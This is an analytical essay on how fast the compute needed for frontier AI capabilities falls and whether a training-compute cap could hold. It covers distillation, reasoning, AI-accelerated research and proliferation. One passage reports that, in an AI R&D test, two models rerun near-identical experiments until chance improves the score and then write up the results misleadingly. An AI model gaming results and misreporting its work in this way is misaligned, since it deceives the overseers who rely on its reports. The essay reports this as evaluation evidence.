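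Anthropic's budget for developing models is large even if its training runs are small. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $250 million at November's rental prices, or about 2.5% of the quarter's spending. The rest includes serving customers and running the experiments that produce better methods, neither of which counts toward the training compute of any single model.

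The estimates may also be out of date, because progress has sped up since 2024. From April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before. Progress now seems to be accelerating further. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

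That estimate covers one company's overall progress, so it can't simply replace the rates above. But if methods improved twice as fast, two years' gains would arrive in one, and a yearly factor of 6 would become 36.

### Longer reasoning as a substitute for training

Reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model to try an approach, check the result and start again if necessary. Each step adds to run-time compute, the computation done when someone uses the model, and more steps tend to produce better answers on hard problems. A developer can therefore reach the same score with a smaller training run by having the model take more steps to answer.

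The effect is large enough that a model with worse pretraining loss can score higher on capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from Kaplan's article on pretraining loss (lower is better). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, has a much better loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. This comparison combines two changes, since o1 had more reinforcement learning and uses more computation on each answer.

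Artificial Analysis isolated the second change by testing the same model at different effort settings. With the same training compute, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scores 36 at its highest setting, about the same as Opus at its lowest, so longer reasoning made up for the gap between a small model and a large one.

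The standard estimates handle this substitution badly. The 2024 estimate of threefold a year misses it entirely because it covers only pre-training. Scher scored each reasoning model at its highest effort setting but counted only its training compute, so compute moved from training to use counts as a pure saving. In the Qwen comparison, for example, the newer model produced about 60 million tokens on the index and the older one about 8.5 million. Scher estimates that running the full set of tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. However, reasoning does not explain the whole gain, since the two models performed about equally on other tests before they were trained to follow instructions or to reason.

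One of Shah's objections was that the cost of obtaining a given benefit is what matters, and that training compute used to be a good proxy for that cost but no longer is because of reasoning models. Scher replied that reasoning is an improvement in methods like any other, and that a single task usually costs too little to stop anyone who wants to do harm. He cited a study in which a successful computer exploit cost about $24 in run-time compute. Shah agreed that such sums would not matter if models could already cause a catastrophe with tasks of that size. But he thought models were still far from that point, and that run-time costs matter at the limit of what models can usefully do.

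Whether longer reasoning saves money overall depends on how often the model is used. Suppose it lets a developer train with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, which saves about $12.6 million at $2 an hour, but raises the cost of each task from $1 to $10. The developer saves money overall up to 1.4 million tasks. A company with many customers would pass that number quickly, while a small group that needs only a few thousand tasks would keep nearly the whole saving. Run-time costs are also falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

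Shah's objection matters less for a legal limit on training compute than for affordability. The limit does not restrict use, so a developer who stays below it by moving computation from training to use is within the law, even if the total cost has not fallen. Scher's choice to count only training compute therefore suits an analysis of the limit, although it exaggerates how much cheaper the capability has become.

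How far a developer can push this depends on whether a model keeps improving when it reasons for longer than it did in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 did not. If such a model had been trained to reason for at most 100,000 tokens, letting it reason for a million would bring no further gain. Some newer models do keep improving, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks companies began to master it only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and computer security.

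With compute extrapolation, where a model does better the longer it runs, training compute no longer sets a firm limit on what the model can do. An authority might test a model at an ordinary level of effort and find it safely below the capability ceiling, but a user with more money could run the same model for much longer and exceed it. The training compute needed to reach the ceiling then depends on how much users will spend per task.

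In the earlier formula, log M / log g, longer reasoning reduces the margin M immediately, while better methods reduce it gradually each year. If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year, a tenfold margin lasts about 15 months. If longer reasoning also makes a model as capable as one trained with three times the compute, the margin is only 3.3-fold and lasts about eight months.

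## Whether small developers get the full saving

Most of the models used to estimate these rates came from companies with thousands of chips and large research staffs. How much a university or mid-sized firm saves depends on how much the same methods help its own training runs, and on how much of those companies' knowledge, data and model output it can obtain.

### Methods that help large runs more

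Some training methods save more compute the larger the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a run of 10^20 FLOP, and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. The smaller run would save 9% of its compute and the larger one 75%. These factors are called compute-equivalent gains. Each is the compute the old method needs for a given performance, divided by the compute the new method needs.

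In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much training compute the main inventions of the past decade save. They changed one component at a time in a small Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and recorded the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most components reduced it by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains over the LSTM, the design the Transformer replaced, gives a factor of 21.7, but the team measured a gain of only 7.9 when it tested the improvements together.

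They then trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million weights for the Transformer. Its advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data multiplies the saving by 3.7, again mostly in large runs, and everything else multiplies it by only 2.6. The total saving since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the saving from the same decade of methods is only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips.

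The large figures depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the trend has to hold over a range many thousands of times wider than the one tested. The study may also understate some effects. It counts mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with compute.

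In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked for methods that do little for small models or harm them. They trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, and added one method at a time. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method | What it does | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
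|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares stored values to save memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | Reorders the arithmetic to suit the chip's memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps values inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the order of the words | 1.87 | 1.35 |
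| The last three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues class the first two methods as dependent on compute and the other three as independent of it. Their results support the first label better than the second, because the combined gain from the "independent" methods fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. The two figures just below 1 for the larger model are also doubtful, because both methods ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. Comparing two model sizes this close together can show that some methods hurt tiny models, but it gives little evidence about runs a million times larger.

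### What small runs have gained

Better data may help small runs more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the published training recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of the same years, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. Together, they cut the compute needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 1.57 a year (range 1.49 to 1.65), or about 15-fold in total.

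Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one can learn from almost any text and performs worse if strict filtering means it is trained on the same text dozens of times. Forethought cites a study that supports this, finding that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A small developer therefore loses part of the gain from new network designs but gets the full benefit of better public data.

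A cheap copy of GPT-2 gives a similar rate. Training the original cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests this 600-fold fall might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from code that uses the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning methods and 8-fold from better data. Byrnes writes as a non-expert and offers the split as a plausibility check. Only the last two factors reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year.

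Both figures are far below the sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues. But they cover only the first stage of training, in runs much smaller than any proposed cap. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is 100,000 times the largest budget that Patel and Han used.

### A small firm can still train a large model

Small runs save less because the gains depend on scale, whoever carries out the run. If a mid-sized firm can pay $2.5 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, its run is about 75 times the 2023 scale for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 3,360-fold gain. At that size, the Transformer and the better rule for dividing compute work as well for the firm as they would for Google.

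The effect becomes important as ceiling-scale training shrinks. If the gain in Davidson's example rises smoothly between the two invented points, the gain from the mixture of experts is about 3.1 at 10^24 FLOP and 2.4 at 10^23. Each time better methods make the necessary run ten times smaller, the gain from a method like this falls by about a quarter. The compute requirement would then keep falling, but more slowly than a constant yearly factor implies.

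Part of the measured progress may also come from using the same methods in ever larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues give an extreme example in which a series of growing mixture-of-experts models appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. Using figures from an earlier version of their paper, Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 with runs growing as they did, but would have doubled about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought concludes that a firm cap on training runs would hold better than the treaty's authors expected when they assumed a threefold fall each year.

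Davidson replies that the distortion is small when the comparison covers only a year or so. In another invented example, a company triples its training compute between 2025 and 2026 and finds that the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. If it tested them at the 2025 scale instead, it would find them 2.5 times as efficient. The distortion also shouldn't affect catch-up estimates such as Scher's, because developers actually made those savings in runs of roughly the size that a cap would cover. It is still unclear whether they could have done so without a stronger model to learn from.

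### Learning from stronger models

Distillation saves compute because a strong model's answers contain worked solutions that the weaker model would otherwise have to find by trial and error. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of a Google language model. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of the original's abilities and took 3% of the original's training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original.

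Gains across a broad set of abilities are probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates a several-fold saving, based on several kinds of patchy evidence. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. The saving also depends on the size of the new model. DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights scores 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%.

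Competitors of the leading developers have used the technique on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Just Security, which reported this, argues that engineering alone does not explain China's apparent efficiency gains.

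Catch-up rates include gains from distillation, or learning from a stronger model, which might not be possible under a cap. If nobody may train a model above the capability ceiling, there is no legal model above it to learn from. Suppose followers can match a two-year-old model with 1/36 of its compute, a sixfold reduction per year, and distillation accounts for a factor of 4. Without distillation, they would need 1/9 of the compute, a threefold reduction per year. Ho and colleagues found little difference when they excluded distilled models, but they could exclude only the models they knew were distilled.

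This objection is weaker if models near the ceiling already exist when the cap takes effect, and many would. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B both took more training compute than the draft treaty would allow, and their weights are public. Under that treaty, a developer could distill from models better than any it could legally train from scratch. If an authority instead set the ceiling just above the best existing models, distillation could bring a follower most of the way to the ceiling, and only the remaining improvement would require independent progress.

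A model can also act as its own teacher. Byrnes mentions distilling longer reasoning into shorter, where the developer has a model reason at length, keeps the good answers, and trains a new model to produce them quickly. This could produce a model better than the best existing one. But it works best where someone can check the answers, and Epoch AI notes that good reasoning across many fields usually also takes large-scale reinforcement learning. The lack of a legal teacher would therefore slow progress past the ceiling but not stop it.

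### Secrecy and the spread of methods

Leading companies publish little about how they train their models, yet followers often work out the main ideas quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that training one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and speculates that o1 took ten times as much.

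Methods spread through conversation, researchers who change jobs, and people who reconstruct a method from public hints. Knowing that a method works is especially useful to followers when its benefits depend on scale. A small laboratory would probably dismiss a method that makes small models worse, so it is unlikely to discover one, but it can adopt the method once a richer laboratory has shown that it works in large runs. Josephson points out that companies with plenty of chips have an advantage in research because they can run experiments large enough to reveal such effects.

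Data is harder to copy than ideas. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on examples written by experts and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and a rival that hears about them still has to produce its own. Rivals also have to find out which details matter. Epoch AI found from the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that both still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the work of research.

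A company can also keep its best models for itself or for selected customers, which blocks distillation as well as copying. A cap might increase secrecy, because a method that gets more out of a legal training run would be worth more to a company that could not train a larger model.

If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year and a firm learns each method six months late, the firm needs about 2.4 times as much compute as the leader at any moment. The requirement still falls at the same rate for both. Secrecy therefore gives an authority a one-time extension equal to the delay, unless companies get steadily better at keeping secrets.

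### Developers short of chips

Chinese companies and the developers of open-weight models offer a test, since most of them have much less compute than the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind on release, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days. The true lag may be longer, because companies may have reached these scores with private models before release.

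Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reports that lag for the best open-weight model on computer security tasks. The choice of test affects the measured lag as much as the field does. *How far behind are open models?* reports four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for.

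These lags are short given the difference in resources. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute, and the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year. With the leader's methods and no other help, the follower would match the leader's model after about 15 months. In four months, the compute needed falls by a factor of only 1.8, which leaves a factor of 5.5 unexplained. With a lag of nine months, as on the private benchmarks, the unexplained factor is 2.6.

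Better engineering could fill this gap, but so could distillation alone, if it saves several-fold as Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with less compute invent better methods than their rivals, which have more chips for experiments and pay higher salaries. It also expects copying to help both sides, since the leaders read their rivals' published work. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the gap in training compute may also be smaller than the gap in spending. The short lag is therefore weak evidence that a developer on its own could do as well with a tenth of the compute.

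Starting from published weights cuts the cost much further, because someone else has already paid for most of the training. The distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 are Alibaba's published Qwen2.5 models with extra training on R1's answers. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of distillation. One pass through that much text takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 32 billion weights, which costs less than $2,000 at November's rent, excluding the cost of producing the answers. A cap that counts the compute used to train the original weights would still cover the new model, but an inspector would have almost no chance of noticing the extra run.

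### The rate for a mid-sized firm

A firm that wants to match an existing model can expect the compute required to fall roughly sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, though it gets the savings some months after the leaders. It can use published methods, public data and the outputs of stronger models, and a run of 10^24 FLOP is large enough to benefit from scale-dependent methods. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is higher, at 10-fold a year with an 80% range of 2 to 50, but it covers the whole field, including companies with secret methods and expensive private data.

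Progress past a ceiling that no model has reached would be slower. Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year is a reasonable lower figure, since it relies only on public recipes and public data. It is probably too low for a run near the cap, because it leaves out reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth up to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Multiplying the 15-fold gain over six years by ten gives 150-fold, or about 2.3-fold a year. If distillation accounts for a factor of 4 every two years, excluding it reduces the sixfold annual rate to threefold. The best-supported estimate for a mid-sized firm without a stronger model to learn from is therefore a two- to threefold fall each year.

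## Whether a cap would slow the research that weakens it

Every rate given so far comes from years when compute was growing fast. Josh You of Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million. OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. Researchers use part of that compute to test new methods. If a cap took that part away, methods might improve more slowly, in which case the cap could be enforced for longer than past trends imply.

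### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute such discoveries have taken. Barnett listed 36 pre-training methods that Meta or DeepSeek had used, drawing on the published descriptions of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models they grew out of. For each method, Barnett estimated the compute for every model trained in the paper that introduced it and added up the results. Where possible, Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

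| Innovation | Year | FLOP for all experiments | Chips, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's working memory over many chips) | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla rule (divides compute between model size and data) | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | unknown |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | unknown |
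| Multi-token prediction (the model predicts several tokens ahead) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | unknown |

Nine of the 36, including ZeRO, took almost no operations. Most of these carry out the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But many needed a lot of chips at once, because they are designed to make the chips in a large cluster work together.

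Barnett then counted how many of the 36 innovations would still have been possible under various compute limits. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute (roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or $5,000 of chip time at November's rental prices) would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

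These limits are much stricter than any proposed compute cap. Barnett's FLOP limit applies to everything a researcher computes over some period, whereas a compute cap applies to each training run. The innovation on the list that used the most compute took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP for all its experiments. The draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would therefore have blocked none of the 36.

### What the count leaves out

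The finding that half of the innovations would have survived covers the past decade as a whole, but recent ones took more compute. All eight from 2024 took more compute than training GPT-2 did. Among methods that needed a significant amount, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year (range 1.86 to 3.38). If that growth continues to 2028, Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

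The result for eight H100s is less certain. Only 23 of the 36 innovations have a hardware figure, and ten of the other 13 took more than 10^22 FLOP, so many of those probably came from large clusters. But eight H100s can complete 10^22 FLOP in about five weeks, so researchers short of chips could have developed some of these methods by waiting longer.

Barnett's totals also leave out failures, because researchers seldom report the ideas they tried and dropped. If researchers use ten times as much compute on failed ideas as on successful ones, the compute needed for an average innovation is 11 times Barnett's figure. The extra compute would matter a great deal under a limit on total research compute but little under a cap on single runs, because each failed experiment is a separate run.

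Another weakness is that the count gives every innovation the same weight. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain they measured to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The Transformer is one of the entries on the list that took the least compute, while the Chinchilla rule took about 50 times GPT-2's compute. A limit at GPT-2's level would have blocked the Chinchilla rule but allowed the Transformer, which was the more valuable of the two. The list also omits reinforcement learning for reasoning, which has since become a major source of progress, and anything that companies developed and kept secret.

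Scale-dependent methods are the most obvious gap, since Barnett did not count most of the later work that confirmed methods at scale. This gap is less serious than it looks for a cap on single runs, because a developer allowed to train with up to 10^24 FLOP needs methods that work at that size and can legally test them there. Law-abiding developers would miss only methods whose benefits appear in larger runs, and they could not use those methods anyway.

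### If progress depends on compute for experiments

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite view, that compute for experiments is what drives progress. They measure capability by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human needs) that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations:

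Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of the methods. F can be any smooth function. E is the compute used for experiments, and λ measures how much progress speeds up as E increases. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so methods keep improving at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing.

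Whitfill and colleagues infer that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon, since both grew at steady rates in the past. They apply this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028, and project that the time horizon will reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029.

The evidence for the model is thin. It implies that time horizon should rise with training compute along the same straight line (on logarithmic scales) whatever the methods, and Whitfill and colleagues tested this. For the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope explained 91% of the variation, with some flattening at the top. They don't consider this decisive, and say other models would fit equally well.

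The most important assumption is that research labour does not affect the speed of progress. Whitfill and colleagues relax it in an appendix, giving labour about two thirds of the weight and compute one third. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. The appendix's formula also gives a rough estimate of what would happen if experiment compute stopped growing. If research staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, methods would eventually improve only 1.35-fold a year. If labour made no difference, progress would gradually slow towards zero.

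Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has estimated the effect of a sudden cut. On that estimate, researchers with five times less compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's that gives the same result:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

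With labour fixed, a fivefold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 5^0.45, or 2.1. The cut would slow progress more if AI models did the research, because fewer chips would also mean fewer copies of the models working. If labour fell fivefold too, progress would be five times slower. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, since many copies of a model working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

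A cap on training runs wouldn't necessarily cause such a cut, because it doesn't limit how many runs a company can do. A tenth of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter, about $1 billion, would pay for around 400 runs of 10^24 FLOP. At first, a cap might even increase the compute available for experiments by freeing chips now used for the largest runs. The longer-term effect is less clear. Companies buy chips partly to train better models than their rivals, and a cap would weaken that motive, but they also need chips to serve customers.

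### AI models as researchers

A cap restricts training new models but lets companies keep using the ones they have. Those models already do a good deal of research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one model carrying out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague prompt. According to the same article, Anthropic considers Claude able to handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making less than a tenth of the decisions about direction.

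The best evidence on how much this speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

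The evidence that remains public comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index consists largely of tasks with clear answers (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), so the figure may not apply to messier work.

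METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI. Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit and puts AI's own share below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas, and that compute produces part of the progress. This argument is compatible with METR's claim about training compute, because it concerns all the compute used in research. If Tadepalli is right, limiting research compute would slow progress considerably, even at a company full of AI researchers.

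To speed up overall progress, AI must speed up researchers by a much larger factor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra reasons that if training compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must then increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra guesses that the increase needed today is around tenfold, because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12.

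Other estimates are much lower. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that the real speed-up of labour at Anthropic was about 1.55 times, and calculated that even a fourfold speed-up would make overall progress only 1.75 times as fast. Either AI's contribution grew enormously in half a year or one of these guesses is very wrong. Output figures do little to settle which. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

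Cotra argues that ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain progress at double speed without faster growth in compute. Under a cap, companies could go on using the models they had, but those models would get better at research only as fast as improved methods allowed within the compute limit. A cap could therefore begin with a burst of progress that later fades. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it studied a company whose compute was growing fourfold a year. Outsiders also can't check that finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

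### Tests of models working alone

Models do much worse when they have to run a whole research project themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

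GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Owen and Bye allowed for the extra training time its method took. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results misleadingly. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also failed to match the human method, even though they had probably been trained on the human paper.

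Other tests had similar results. The AI company Prime Intellect let several models do research without internet access, and none produced a fundamentally new method, though some were far better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

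These results are evidence against the idea that AI could soon replace researchers. They are weaker evidence against METR's finding, because at Anthropic people still choose directions and check results. Training efficiency is also unusually easy for AI to improve, since a computer can score each attempt by the loss a model reaches with a set amount of compute. Such work can take so little compute that no cap on large runs would affect it. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, models tried to shorten the training of an image classifier on a single A100, the chip that preceded the H100.

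### Plausible rates under a cap

Having less compute for experiments slows research, while more help from AI speeds it up. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold increase in research labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast, which almost exactly offsets a fivefold cut in compute. Doubling the speed of progress squares the factor by which the compute required falls each year, and halving the speed reduces that factor to its square root.

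The table applies this to the rates for a mid-sized firm, which appear unchanged in the middle row.

| Conditions under the cap | Speed of progress | Yearly fall, no stronger model | Yearly fall, matching an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute falls fivefold, no extra help from AI | half | 1.4× to 1.7× | 2.4× |
| The two effects cancel, or neither is large | unchanged | 2× to 3× | 6× |
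| Experiment compute holds up, AI doubles the speed | double | 4× to 9× | 36× |

If experiment compute stopped growing for many years, the rate could fall below the top row, to the 1.35-fold a year implied by Whitfill and colleagues' formula, or lower. The bottom row's 36-fold fall every year is very unlikely to last, because AI's contribution would have to keep growing. That row also assumes that a mid-sized firm gets the full benefit of an acceleration that METR measured at one of the richest and most secretive developers.

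For a ceiling that no model has reached, a reasonable range is 1.4-fold to 9-fold a year, with twofold to threefold the most likely. The upper half of that range becomes more likely if the cap limits only the size of training runs and leaves companies their chips and existing models. If the supply of chips for research shrinks as well, the lower half becomes more likely.

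## How many actors can afford to train at the ceiling

If the compute requirement falls threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, ceiling-scale training gets 4.2 times cheaper annually. More organisations can then afford it. The richest developers get the same savings, and how they use them affects how dangerous it is for ceiling-scale training to spread.

### The leaders' head start

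Pilz and colleagues model this process with three groups of developers. Large compute investors pay for the biggest runs and advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as smaller AI companies and large firms in other industries, spend a lot but lag behind the frontier. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues assume that each group's spending stays constant, that all groups benefit equally from better chips and methods, and that each can use only models it trains itself.

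Suppose a dangerous capability X appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. Large investors reach X first. As training gets cheaper, actors with less money can afford to reach it, and eventually individuals can too (the access effect). Large investors can also train better models for the same money (the performance effect), so by the time a small company reaches X, the large investors may already have a more dangerous capability, Y.

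If budgets stay constant, so does the followers' delay. If training costs fall 4.2-fold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget is 3.2 years behind (log 100 / log 4.2). In practice, leaders have lengthened the delay by raising their spending faster than others and keeping some of their methods secret.

Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use the term "critical period" for the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads to many others. In this period, leading developers can warn governments and build defences. For example, a company whose model can find software vulnerabilities can help fix them before weaker models can exploit them. Leading developers also have more chips, so they can run many more copies of a defensive model than an attacker can run of an offensive one.

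A head start helps less where attack is easier than defence. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a model that predicts protein structures may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. Some dangerous models may not need much compute. AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

### What a cap does to the head start

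Pilz and colleagues also consider a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is of little use. Classifiers for handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then extra compute has given the leaders almost no advantage. At the ceiling, the performance effect weakens but the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up.

The result is similar if an authority keeps lowering the cap to hold a fixed capability ceiling. Law-abiding leaders have to stop below the ceiling however much money they have, while the price of reaching it keeps falling for everyone. In the example above, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget can afford to reach the ceiling after 3.2 years, and the leader still has no better model by then.

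If the authority never lowers the cap, leaders keep improving through better methods but lose their advantage in training compute over anyone who can pay for a run of the permitted size. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, such a run costs about $25 million at November's rental prices.

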